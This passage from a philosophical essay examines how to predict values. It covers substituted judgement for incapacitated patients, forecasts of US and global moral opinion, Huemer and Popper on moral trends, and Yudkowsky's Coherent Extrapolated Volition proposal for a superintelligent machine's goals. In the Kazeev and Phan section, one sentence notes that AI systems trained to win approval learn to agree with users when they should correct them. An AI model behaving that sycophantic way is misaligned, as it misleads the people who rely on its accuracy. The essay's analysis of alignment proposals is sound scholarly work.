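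Substituted judgement allows only the corrections that the patient herself would have accepted, which are far fewer than an ideal reasoner would make. Ruth's belief about ventilators can be corrected because she would probably have believed her doctor about the odds. The Witness's belief about God also concerns a matter of fact, but she has heard the arguments against her faith many times and kept it, so that belief should not be corrected.

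Reflection may still affect how much a forecast matters. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, discuss an argument by the philosopher Daniel Brudney, who compares a devout, lifelong Jehovah's Witness with a lukewarm recent convert who has belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse a blood transfusion, but Brudney thinks the lifelong Witness's refusal should carry much more weight. He thinks a forecast's authority depends on how coherent the patient's values were, how stable they were over her life, how committed she was to them, and how far she had reflected on and affirmed them.

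One objection is that doctors would have to respect the convert's refusal if he were conscious, however recent his faith. Brudney can reply that a conscious convert is exercising his right to decide. On this view, once he is unconscious there is no decision to respect, and his past values matter only because they were part of who he was. This reply is plausible, but it makes it easy for doctors to discount values they don't share, because they would have to judge how deeply a stranger had thought about his religion.

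A forecast also has less authority when the patient still has feelings about his life. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a man of 70 with severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia, and a prediction that 90 per cent of similar people would refuse antibiotics. If he smiles at his breakfast and likes to sit in the sun, following his earlier preferences may mean refusing treatment for someone who enjoys his days. The English Act requires doctors to consider his present feelings as well as his past ones. As far as anyone can tell, S has no present feelings that could conflict with the forecast.

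Earp and colleagues report Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor could draft a person's advance directive while she is still well enough to reflect on it and correct it. Ruth would have read that she was likely to refuse a ventilator. If she had told her doctor that she would refuse because nobody comes off one, he could have told her that most people in her condition do.

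## Forecasting public moral opinion from arguments and trends

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) tries to forecast what a whole country will think is right, whereas S's doctors wanted to forecast one patient's choice. It gives predictions for 102 moral opinions, on subjects such as abortion, spanking and the death penalty, for every second year from 2020 to 2030. Suppose the paper predicts that most Americans will accept a practice in 2030 that most reject today. If the prediction is good, does it give anyone a reason to accept the practice now?

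The forecasters based their predictions on the arguments that people can give for each side, so they might be predicting that people will come to recognise something. It would be easy to rule this out if they had only extended a trend line.

### Why some opinions spread

Their predictions rest on moral argument theory, which Eriksson and Strimling proposed in 2015. The theory borrows from psychology the idea that people use only a few kinds of moral argument. Nearly everyone cares about arguments based on harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Arguments based on authority, loyalty and purity matter to conservatives but much less to liberals (in the American sense).

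Suppose a town has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group supports gay marriage. One month, 100 liberal supporters and 100 liberal opponents each hear an argument from someone who disagrees with them. People usually argue for gay marriage on grounds of fairness and liberty, and this persuades 20 of the 100 opponents. They usually argue against it on grounds of purity and authority, which persuades only 12 of the 100 supporters. The number of liberal supporters rises from 500 to 508. Conservatives care about both kinds of argument, so equal numbers of them switch each way. But the next month there are slightly more supporters, so conservatives hear arguments for gay marriage slightly more often and begin to shift toward supporting it too.

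To turn this into a forecast, the researchers needed to know which side of each issue had more support from widely accepted arguments. They asked people a question, such as whether they favoured the death penalty for murder, and showed them a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". People ticked the arguments that supported their own answer, and then those they thought the other side would use. An opinion's argument advantage is the share of people who ticked an argument for it minus the share who ticked that argument for the opposite opinion, averaged over the widely accepted arguments. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the opposite opinion has the advantage.

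Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, work through one person's answers. She thinks that two of the four widely accepted kinds of argument (harm and fairness) support "yes" and one (liberty) supports "no", so her score for "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. They averaged such scores over about 100 people for each of 27 opinions, and the averages ranged from −0.24 to 0.28.

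Liberals and conservatives gave very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 27 opinions. Without this agreement, the scores might only measure the raters' own opinions. Someone who opposes gay marriage can still see that the arguments about fairness are on its supporters' side.

### From a score to a percentage

An opinion can't have less than 0 or more than 100 per cent support, so Strimling and colleagues didn't simply add a few points each year. They used the logit, which is the logarithm of the number of people who hold an opinion divided by the number who don't. It is 0 when support is 50 per cent, and about 2.2 when support is 90 per cent. Their model is

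logit(next) = logit(now) + c, where c = α + β × argument advantage.

To find α and β, they estimated the past trend of each of 97 opinions in the General Social Survey, a regular interview survey of American adults. They then fitted a straight line relating these trends to the argument advantages. With data up to 2018, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24. Because α was zero, an opinion with no argument advantage should neither gain nor lose support.

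Suppose 40 per cent of people held an opinion in 2018 and its argument advantage is 0.2. Then c is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048. The researchers don't state the unit of time, but they write their dates as calendar years, so c is most naturally read as the change in one year. Over ten years, the logit then rises by 0.48, from −0.405 to 0.075, which corresponds to 52 per cent support. If c is instead the change between surveys two years apart, the logit rises by only 0.24 and support reaches 46 per cent, so the choice of unit determines whether the model forecasts a majority in 2028. The accuracy figures below don't depend on the unit, since the researchers presumably used the same one to fit the model and to apply it.

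The obvious alternative is trend projection, which estimates c for each opinion from that opinion's own history. If support in four surveys was 48, 51, 47 and 52 per cent, however, it is hard to tell a slow rise from sampling error. The argument model estimates only α and β, using all the opinions at once, so errors in individual trends partly cancel out. It can also forecast opinion on a question that nobody has asked before.

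### How well the forecasts did

The researchers checked how well each method would have predicted opinion in 2018 from earlier surveys. They then registered their forecasts for the next survey before its results came out. The table gives mean squared errors, so a forecast off by 3 percentage points adds 9 to the total before averaging.

| Forecast | Argument model | Trend projection | No change |
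|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 from 2010 (63 opinions) | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2018 from 2012 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 2018 from 2014 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2018 from 2016 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Registered test, 2021 (60 opinions) | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| The same, leaving out 14 opinions | 15.7 | 18.3 | 21.3 |

An error of 19.9 corresponds to a typical miss of about 4.5 percentage points, and an error of 44.9 to about 6.7. Over eight years, the argument model was clearly more accurate than trend projection, and both were much more accurate than assuming no change. Over two years, the argument model and trend projection were almost equally accurate.

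These earlier forecasts used information that no one could have had in 2010, because the researchers measured the argument advantages years later. By then, campaigns for gay marriage had made arguments about fairness familiar even to people who would not have thought of them in 2010. If opinions acquire good arguments as they gain support, the scores partly reflect the changes they are supposed to predict.

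The registered test doesn't have this problem, but the pandemic disrupted it. The 2020 survey was delayed until the following winter and moved from people's homes to the internet, and the response rate fell from 60 per cent to 17 per cent. The researchers increased their predicted changes by half to allow for the extra year. They had said beforehand that the theory would succeed if it predicted better than assuming no change. It did, by more than sampling error would explain, but the typical prediction error fell only from about 5.7 points to 5.4.

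Trend projection did exactly as well as the model. The researchers had expected the two methods to be hard to tell apart over such a short period, so this is not a failure. *The triumph of secular individualism*, a press release from the researchers' own institute, the Institute for Futures Studies, quotes Strimling as saying that the model did "considerably better than all known methods". That fairly describes the forecasts from 2010, but not the registered test.

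The police killing of George Floyd set off nationwide protests a few months before this survey began, and a mob attacked the United States Capitol while the survey was under way. The researchers therefore ran another comparison without 14 questions connected to these events, such as whether people who advocate a military takeover should be allowed to speak in public. On that subject, the argument model did worse than assuming no change. With the 14 questions left out, the model beat trend projection. The researchers hadn't registered this comparison, so it deserves less weight. But they kept the question on spanking, where their forecast missed by nearly 10 points, so they didn't simply drop their worst results.

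The model also predicted the direction of change correctly for 68 per cent of the 60 opinions, compared with 60 per cent for trend projection. A much simpler rule, that every issue moves towards the liberal side, might have done about as well without any data on arguments. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, the opinion with the argument advantage was also the more popular one among liberals on 90 of 108 issues, so the rule would usually have predicted the same direction as the model. The theory is more useful for explaining why some issues move faster than others.

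The researchers expected the theory's predictions to become distinguishable from trend projections from 2022 onwards, so later surveys can test the theory more severely. The theory also makes some bold predictions. According to the Institute for Futures Studies, most Americans in 2022 rejected the idea that parents should share parental leave equally, but most will accept it within 15 years.

### Ninety-four societies

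This trend in American opinion could have purely American causes. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, therefore examined surveys on 33 moral issues from 94 societies, although no issue had data from all 94. They asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments supported each side of these issues, and the two countries' scores were almost identical.

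Opinions with a larger argument advantage tended to gain support faster worldwide, with a correlation of 0.63. A narrower, preregistered analysis gave correlations of 0.87 for ten issues and 0.54 for another fifteen. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage, 0.57, and the odds that a person accepted it nearly doubled every ten years. At that rate, acceptance in a society would rise from 40 per cent to about 56 per cent in a decade.

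These are explanations of past changes, not forecasts, and they assume that Americans and Greeks today rate the arguments as people elsewhere would have in the 1980s. Some opinions also clearly moved against the arguments. The idea that legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens lost support despite an argument advantage of 0.47. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration made people worry about its social and economic effects, which the theory leaves out. The belief that parents can be justified in beating their children gained a little support across the 35 societies with data, even though the arguments were against it. That increase fits badly with the institute's earlier prediction that support for corporal punishment would soon become marginal around the world.

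A further result makes it harder to say why opinions changed. The researchers also scored how strongly arguments from authority, loyalty and purity favoured each opinion. Opinions that these arguments favoured tended to lose support, with a correlation of −0.65, as strong as the main result. The theory can explain this, because arguments about fairness and arguments about authority often favour opposite sides. But the same pattern would appear if arguments about fairness had persuaded nobody and people had merely become less willing to obey religious and parental authority.

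### Whether the better-supported opinion is right

The best case for treating these forecasts as evidence of what is right depends on how arguments change people's minds. According to Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, an argument can show a person that values she already holds support a different opinion. Someone who cares about fairness but opposes gay marriage without having thought about it much may notice that the two don't fit. If she changes her mind, she has removed a conflict among her own values. A forecast based on many such changes would come close to predicting where reflection leads.

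Some findings support this. Eriksson and colleagues compared support for 35 policies between people who did well on a short vocabulary test and people who did badly. The larger a policy's argument advantage, the more its support tended to rise with vocabulary score (correlation 0.85). In the study of discussion frequency, liberals who talked about politics more often were more likely to hold the opinions with the argument advantage.

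Among conservatives, though, frequent discussion made almost no difference, and those with large vocabularies were no more likely than other conservatives to support legal abortion. If clear thinking by itself led to these opinions, it should have led conservatives to them too. The researchers attribute the difference to conservatives starting from broader values. In that case, the forecasts show what follows from caring about harm, fairness, liberty and little else. This is useful evidence for someone who already has those values, but a conservative can agree that an opinion follows from them and still reject it.

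How widely an argument is accepted depends on its audience. If half the people in a country cared only about purity, loyalty and authority, and the other half cared about every kind of argument, the same equations would imply that opinions supported by purity would spread. A forecaster could predict this just as accurately, but nobody would think her success strengthened the case for purity.

The equations also imply that if everyone cared equally about every kind of argument, neither side would have an edge and there would be no trend. Opinion moves only because some people give no weight to arguments about loyalty and authority. They are right to ignore these arguments only if loyalty and authority don't matter. The 30-year-old's belief that she owes most to those who gave her most is partly about loyalty, and the score would leave that part out.

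The score also does not distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Someone who believes that the death penalty deters murderers can say that it prevents harm, and her tick counts the same whether or not she is right. A tick also counts the same whether the harm is a bruise or a thousand deaths. The conservatives in the model change their minds only because they hear one side more often, which looks more like drift than learning, in the first section's terms.

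### Huemer's argument from the long trend

In "A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics" (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the direction of moral change is evidence about which values are correct. He considers several centuries, a much longer period than any survey covers, in which many societies abolished slavery, stopped torturing criminals and gave women the vote. Huemer thinks these societies were becoming more liberal, meaning that they increasingly respected people as equals and objected to needless violence and coercion. He argues that the best explanation is that liberal values are objectively correct and that people have gradually come to recognise this.

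Some sceptics say that evolution and culture gave us our moral beliefs without regard to whether they were true. Huemer replies that these sceptics can't explain why moral beliefs in so many different societies have changed in the same direction. If people in separate rooms keep adjusting their watches, and the watches gradually come to agree, the people can probably see a clock. Similarly, societies whose moral beliefs converge are probably responding to moral truths.

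But these societies' moral views might also have changed in the same direction because of a shared influence, which may have misled them all. Most of the societies became richer, more urban and better connected during the same period. *Predicting Future Morality*, a forum post, reports the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that changing circumstances explain recent moral change better than progress in moral reasoning does. Its example is the sexual revolution, which followed the contraceptive pill.

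In that case people may not have corrected any mistake. When sex before marriage often led to a pregnancy that ruined a woman's prospects, people had a strong reason to warn against it, and the pill removed much of that reason. The explanation works less well for slavery. Machines may have made it easier to give up slaves, but hardly anyone now thinks that owning people was acceptable until the machines arrived. Huemer can say that wealth and machines removed people's motives for defending a practice they could already have seen was wrong.

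Moral argument theory is also a rival to Huemer's explanation, because it accounts for the trend without assuming that any of the opinions are true. Huemer could reply that nearly everyone cares about harm and fairness, and that they may do so because these things matter. But people who live in groups would also have practical reasons to discourage violence and cheating, so he needs a further argument to show that moral truth is part of the explanation.

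It is also hard to check whether the trend leads towards the truth. We would need moral questions to which we already knew the answers, so that we could count how often opinion moved the right way. But we would choose those answers using our present convictions, which the trend helped to form. A seventeenth-century bishop who saw figures for modern divorce and church attendance would conclude that people had been getting worse for 300 years. Huemer can answer that we are entitled to be confident that slavery is wrong, whatever the bishop thinks. That seems right, but then our confidence doesn't come from the trend.

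### When nobody changes their mind

Public opinion can change a great deal without anyone being persuaded. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 adults accept euthanasia, and no adult changes their mind. Over ten years, 150 old people die, of whom 30 accepted it, and 150 young people reach adulthood, of whom 105 accept it. Support rises from 40 to 47.5 per cent. Sociologists call this process generational replacement.

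In "Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data" (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined how common lasting changes of mind are. They used General Social Survey interviews in which the same people answered the same questions several times between 2006 and 2014. If people revise their views in response to new information, a person who changes her answer should usually stick to the new one. If her views settled when she was young, her answers should vary around the same point. Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, the results were mixed but fitted the second account better. Most changes were temporary or came from measurement error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

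This weakens the case for treating a trend as a record of what people have learnt. In the example of the town, no adult was persuaded to change their preference, and none drifted into a new one, so the trend reflects neither learning nor drift.

In reply, Eriksson and colleagues suggest that young people take their first opinions from the older generation, then discuss moral questions and change their minds more often than they will later in life. On this account, arguments have much of their effect before people's opinions settle, and a survey of adults shows mostly the results. That is plausible, and the young people in the example may have better reasons than the old people they replaced. But the percentages would look the same if the young people had copied their friends.

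### Popper's attack on moral futurism

Even if arguments drive the whole trend, someone might wrongly conclude that we should adopt the morality of the coming age because it is coming. Karl Popper criticised this view, which he called moral futurism, in chapter 22 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He was mainly thinking of Marxists who expected the working class to win and took this as a reason to adopt its morality in advance. Popper thought Marx's own hatred of exploitation was far more than a wish to be on the winning side.

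Popper compared moral futurism with the view that whatever a society now accepts is right. On that view nobody can criticise existing morality, because it sets the standard. Moral futurism differs only in taking the morality of the future as the standard ("coming might is right"), so nobody can criticise that morality either.

He also argued that someone who is certain of their forecast of which morality will prevail still has to decide whether to support that morality, which is a moral question. Sartre's gambler was in the same position. Moral futurism makes the forecast a standard, as Spencer's opponents accused him of doing.

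Moral futurism is hard to accept when the forecast is of moral decline. Suppose a forecaster who has never been wrong predicts that 80 per cent of Americans will approve of torturing thieves in 2070. A moral futurist must then say that we ought to approve of it already, or at least that it will be right in 2070. If the forecaster adds that only 10 per cent will approve in 2120, the futurist must also say which year's opinion counts. He could choose the later year, but opinion may change again by 2170. If he chooses the last opinion humans ever hold, it may be that of a few cruel survivors of some disaster.

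Moral futurism also gives the wrong explanation when the future turns out well. An abolitionist in 1780 was right that slavery was wrong. On this view, he was right because his side was going to win, and he would have been mistaken if the slave owners had won for good.

The futurist could answer that history won't lead to torture, because people improve in the long run. But to call a change an improvement, he needs a standard that doesn't depend on what people will come to think, and he can use that standard to judge torture directly.

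### What forecasts are still good for

Huemer thinks that liberal values spread because they are right. Popper's argument doesn't refute this view, because Huemer treats the trend only as evidence and can therefore say that a future majority in favour of torture would be mistaken. But if trends are evidence, he also has to count a trend away from his values as evidence against them.

Taking such a forecast seriously may reduce someone's confidence in a moral view only slightly. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that torturing thieves is wrong, so her odds are 19 to 1. She also thinks that public opinion moves towards the truth on 7 moral questions out of 10. A forecast of growing support for torturing thieves should then reduce her odds to 19 × 3/7, or about 8 to 1, which leaves her 89 per cent sure and still able to oppose it. If she learns that opinion will change only because a government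 will hide what happens to the victims, she should ignore the forecast and return to 95 per cent.

The figure of 7 out of 10 is invented, and the bishop's example suggests that nobody has a neutral way of estimating it. A cautious person might therefore put it near 5 out of 10, and she would then learn almost nothing from the forecast about whether torture is wrong.

She can still use the forecast to plan. If she believes that support for torture will grow, she has a reason to campaign now for a constitutional ban that will be hard to repeal. Parfit's nobleman signed away his land for a similar reason. A politician who expects most voters to support equal parental leave by 2037 might start working out how to pay for it. She and the politician both prepare for future opinion without treating it as a guide to what is right.

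Surveys have found that worldwide support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens has fallen, even though people on both sides think the arguments from harm, fairness and liberty favour equal rights. The second finding is more useful to someone who is unsure about the question, because she can assess the arguments herself. She can ask what the rights are, who would lose by sharing them and whether it is unfair to withhold them. If the arguments convince her, she has a reason to support equal rights even if public support keeps falling.

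## Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that uses both methods

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes predicting opinions that nobody may ever hold, whereas the forecasts in the last section were about what Americans will think in 2030. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wanted to know what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than any person. He distrusted any list of moral principles that programmers might write, because the programmers could be wrong and might be unable to correct the machine afterwards. Instead, he wanted the machine to work out what humanity would want if people were better informed and more mature, and to act on that. "Extrapolated" here means working out what these improved people would want, not extending a trend.

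### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B. Someone who knew where the diamond was and handed him box A would not be helping him.

Yudkowsky describes what would go wrong in several ways. One is that Fred will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B, which is a forecast of regret like the one Marta's doctor relied on. Another is that Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. This description is about an informed Fred, as Railton's theory was about an informed Lonnie. Both tests favour box B here, but they can give different results, as they did for the sedative drink that Lonnie came to want.

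The choice between the boxes is easy because the informed Fred differs from the real one in a single belief. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what program Fred would want the machine to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to settle moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expects different possible futures would lead Fred to write different programs.

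### Correcting Fred and letting him grow up

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Some of these conditions remove errors, while others let people develop in ways that may not correct anything.

Knowing more removes errors, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. Thinking faster mostly corrects errors too. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see with another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear were enough. But Yudkowsky also lets "faster" include thinking smarter, with extra neurons if necessary. If Fred had twice as many neurons, he might want different things because he had become a different sort of person, not because he had finished a piece of reasoning.

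To explain the next condition, Yudkowsky supposes that Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If the machine predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it leaves the murder out of his volition.

Part of this corrects a mistake, because Fred is wrong about his own motive. But he could know that he hates Steve and go on hating him. Reducing the hatred changes his character, and it counts as an improvement only because Fred wants to change in that way. If he wished he were more ruthless, the same condition would make him more ruthless, and it would leave Caligula, who is content with himself, as he is.

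The condition that people grow up further together describes development. Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell, because people change through contact with one another, and Yudkowsky hopes this contact helps make them nicer. But a village that grows up together for another century may learn from its quarrels or become more set in its prejudices, so the condition allows drift as well as learning. Yudkowsky lets the procedure ignore some social influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show, but someone has to judge which influences are bad.

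He wants that judgement to come from the people themselves. Under a further clause, the machine should count only the desires and traits that a person would want it to count. If Fred doesn't want his hatred to influence the result, the machine should ignore it.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust the machine's answer, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

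Spread is high when the machine can't predict a single outcome. For example, it may only be able to predict a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. The uncertainty may come from real randomness, from facts the machine lacks, or from calculations too long for it to carry out.

Muddle is high when a person's wishes conflict. Suppose Fred will refuse a banana if he is offered one and complain if he isn't. The machine may predict both reactions with certainty, so there is no spread, but neither option will satisfy him.

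Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. It is short if he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, as Fred would about the box. It is medium if he would need a long education before the result seemed obvious, which is where Yudkowsky puts the verdict about Steve. It is long if Fred would find the result incomprehensible, not merely annoying.

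Yudkowsky thinks that people helping one another should rarely act on a predicted wish that is far from what the person wants now. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept that, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering. Doctors apply a similar rule when they withhold blood from a Jehovah's Witness who refuses it. Yudkowsky would let the machine go further because he expects it to predict better than people do.

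The machine would also need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doubts that this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but he thinks it probably is a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. The strength and clarity of preferences also count, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If spread and muddle are too high, the machine should consult a programmer or shut down safely, and must not guess.

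These precautions are sensible, but they test the prediction, not the values it describes. Caligula's love of torture has little spread or muddle, and he would immediately agree with the machine's account of it. It would therefore do well on all three measures, though the machine might still overrule him because billions of other people objected.

### A prediction about people who don't exist

Someone asked Yudkowsky whether the machine would treat the volitions of past and present people as data and extend the trends. He answered that it would model each person's mind in detail and estimate what that person would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years.

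The machine is therefore predicting what idealised people would think, and its answer could resemble an opinion forecast. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, it might predict with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated people would agree with some proposition. Because those people are idealised, the prediction doesn't imply that anyone will ever agree with the proposition.

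Suppose a government teaches children for 30 years that foreigners feel no pain, and a forecaster correctly predicts that 70 per cent of adults will approve of torturing foreign prisoners in 2060. The machine could accept this forecast and still predict that only 5 per cent would approve if they knew that foreigners feel pain as they do. If a comet killed everyone in 2050, nobody would be left to approve in 2060, but the prediction about informed people could still be true.

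This protects the machine from Popper's objection to adopting whichever morality is going to win, but makes its predictions much harder to check. An opinion forecaster can check a prediction against the next survey. When the extrapolation is short, the machine's programmers could do something similar by opening the boxes and asking Fred which one he wants. Passing thousands of such tests would show that the machine can predict how people respond to one new fact, but it would be weak evidence that it can predict what they would want after another fifty years together.

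Yudkowsky wrote that the machine's output would have "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He mainly wanted a fair way to avoid imposing his own morality on everyone else. Yet he also said that the best he could do was to call right whatever answer he would give if he met the conditions himself. He therefore came close to using idealised reflection as a standard, at least for his own values.

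### Where Fred spends his fifty years

Before the machine can predict what Fred would want after another fifty years, someone has to decide where he would spend those years, whom he would meet and what he would read. Lukas Gloor discusses such choices in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in a series arguing against moral realism. He distinguishes the environment in which someone reflects, which determines her options, from her strategy for using them.

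His favourite environment is something like a comfortable mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser who knows a lot of philosophy and tries not to take sides. A visitor can run simulations to see what she would think if she had been born into a poorer family or read the same authors in a different order. When she has finished, she gives the adviser an exact statement of her values.

Even this pleasant arrangement could affect her conclusions. If she spends years there alone, she may become lonely and bored. If she brings her friends, she may want to impress them, or give their values extra weight because she loves them. Without competition for status, she might think more honestly, but she might also adopt values she would never be motivated to live by. Because the outside world is on pause, nobody needs rescuing, and someone who would have devoted her life to fighting malaria may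 never feel the desperation that would have led her to do it.

The order of the arguments matters too. Gloor points to a model in which a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she brings them into equilibrium with everything she has read so far. On this model, the books she reads first have an advantage. An informed Lonnie faced the same problem when he learnt about the shop and the travelling.

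Applying Yudkowsky's conditions in a different order can also give different results. Suppose Fred admires fierce warriors. If the machine first makes him more the person he wishes he were, he becomes fierce, and learning afterwards what war does to people doesn't trouble him. If he learns about war first, he may stop admiring warriors and wish he were gentle. Yudkowsky would let the machine try a second order if the first produced no agreement among people. But agreement doesn't show that the second order is better, since an order that made everyone fierce might also produce wide agreement.

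Someone also has to decide when reflection stops. Suppose Fred would oppose eating animals after ten years of thought, approve of it after twenty and oppose it again after thirty. Even if the machine predicted all three opinions perfectly, someone would still have to decide which one it should act on. Gloor contrasts people who guard the convictions they already have with people who try to learn as much as possible before forming any. The second group can't keep an open mind for ever, because the procedure has to produce an answer. If there were moral truths, these people could stop reflecting when they found them. Since Gloor thinks there probably aren't, he doubts that any one stopping point is right for everybody.

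The visitor might also go badly wrong. She could try a simulated pleasure as an experiment and still be enjoying it centuries later, having forgotten her ideals. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it. To them this might feel like being convinced by a moral argument, but an observer would suspect that something had gone wrong. The adviser could also mislead her less dramatically, through its choice of words.

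### Choosing the procedure

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers choose the first version of the procedure. He admits that leaving things to humanity is still a decision, and that different starting points may lead to different results. He hopes the first version only needs to be good enough to identify the procedure people would want in its place.

Someone suggested relying on the wisest people instead. Yudkowsky replied that the machine can't tell who is wise without using somebody's judgement of wisdom. He illustrated this with an invented word, "flongy", whose meaning nobody can discover by asking how she would define it if she were flongier. A person can, however, ask how she would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. Once she is wiser by that definition, she can use her new wisdom to revise it, and then repeat the process.

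Yudkowsky's method avoids the circle because "knew more" and "thought faster" don't mention wisdom. But it still begins with her present judgement, which may be bad. If she thinks wisdom means obeying her father, more knowledge may only make her better at obeying him. She could also discover that he is a fool, but the method doesn't guarantee that she will.

Gloor concludes instead that if people are competent to choose the company, the order of the books and the stopping point, they may also be competent to form some moral convictions now. They have had far more practice judging cruelty than designing virtual-reality experiments. This is a good reason not to suspend every conviction until reflection is over. It doesn't show that all procedures are equally good, because nearly everyone, whatever their moral theory, would reject one in which Fred eats the sweet.

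The designers therefore need some prior standard for which changes in Fred would be improvements. They need only a rough idea of what counts as manipulation to keep him away from the sweet, but they would need to know much more to decide whether he should spend fifty years among monks or merchants. They could ask him, but his answer would depend on who he was when they asked.

Yudkowsky proposed two checks on the designers. They could try only a few procedures, perhaps three, because designers who keep trying until they like the result have chosen the result themselves. They might also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. The improved values would then count only if someone with unimproved values approved of them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure a Last Judge would be necessary, and he worried that the judge might veto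 a better future than he could appreciate. A judge from 1800 might have done so, since even most American abolitionists at that time would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

### What makes Fred able to become wiser

Critics of Yudkowsky's proposal complain that he has no theory of what enables a person to question her own aims. They use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner which, given a map of the whole Earth and unlimited time to plan, would clean more floors but never question whether clean floors matter.

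The question matters in practice because the machine would work with a model of Fred, and the model might leave out whatever makes him capable of becoming wiser. A model built only from his shopping records might predict his purchases very well, but using it to simulate fifty years of his life would probably improve only the simulated Fred's choice of groceries.

The critics also ask why the machine should consult what a wiser Fred would want, when nobody would tell it to consult his dreams. A fairly good answer is that what Fred wants after careful thought already takes account of his judgement about what to do, whereas he can dismiss a dream about burning down his house without changing his mind about anything. Yudkowsky says he means to extrapolate the psychology of decision-making, including moral argument, so the machine would not consult just any mental state.

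Yudkowsky could also reply that people can copy a process without understanding it. A good recording captures the tone of a violin even if the sound engineer can't explain what produces it, and a detailed enough model of Fred's brain might capture his ability to question himself. Yudkowsky expected the attempt to fail early and harmlessly if the machine could not predict human moral judgements.

But he also thought a crude model might be enough to predict some things. Such a model could predict Fred's present judgements well and still be wrong about what Fred would think after fifty years. The programmers might not notice the error, because they already expect a wiser Fred to have some views they find strange.

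### A floor that doesn't depend on what people want

A machine that can't extrapolate people's values might instead aim at things we can measure without asking people what they want. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, accept that people's present preferences are a bad target, but object that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down", because it still counts an answer as correct only if humanity would want it. They propose a "floor", a minimum standard that AI systems should be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law.

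They think each part of the floor has an external test. For a medical recommendation, the test is whether it makes the patient healthier, which it can fail to do even if she likes it. Her approval is a poor substitute for this test, because AI systems trained to win approval learn to agree with their users even when they should correct them.

This is more practical than asking what humanity would want after another fifty years, but it still depends partly on volition. Kazeev and Phan defend the floor partly by saying that it expresses what people hope for when they reflect on the AI they would want. That is probably true, and most people would agree after only a little reflection, but it is still an appeal to reflection. Checking a machine's accuracy against the facts can't show whether accuracy matters more than comfort. Kazeev and Phan concede that their choice of external tests comes from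 a particular tradition, and reply that AI developers have already accepted it in practice.

The floor also leaves many questions of value open. If a school could raise either its pupils' earnings or their independence, Kazeev and Phan would let the user choose the goal. This suits a machine that gives advice, but it would not settle what sort of future Yudkowsky's machine should bring about.

They also claim that the floor would keep AI systems from endorsing domestic violence, which is doubtful. They report that parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. A competent, accurate and honest AI system can tell a father that beating his daughter will harm her development. If he answers that obedience is worth the harm, he has made no factual error and may not be breaking the law. The system needs a view about how much her welfare matters to tell him that he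 is wrong.

### If people's values never converge

Yudkowsky expected some agreement because the wishes of two nations that hate each other tend to cancel out, whereas Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's love for everyone adds up. He also expected disagreements to shrink as people corrected factual mistakes, thought more carefully and gave less weight to impulses they disliked in themselves. But he wrote that the machine must not force agreement, and that it might find that humanity doesn't want anything coherent.

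Yudkowsky also worried that people might agree on something terrible. For example, 80 per cent of them might turn out to be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He accepted that his proposal didn't rule this out. He thought the programmers could refuse to go ahead but should not rewrite the procedure to get the outcome they preferred.

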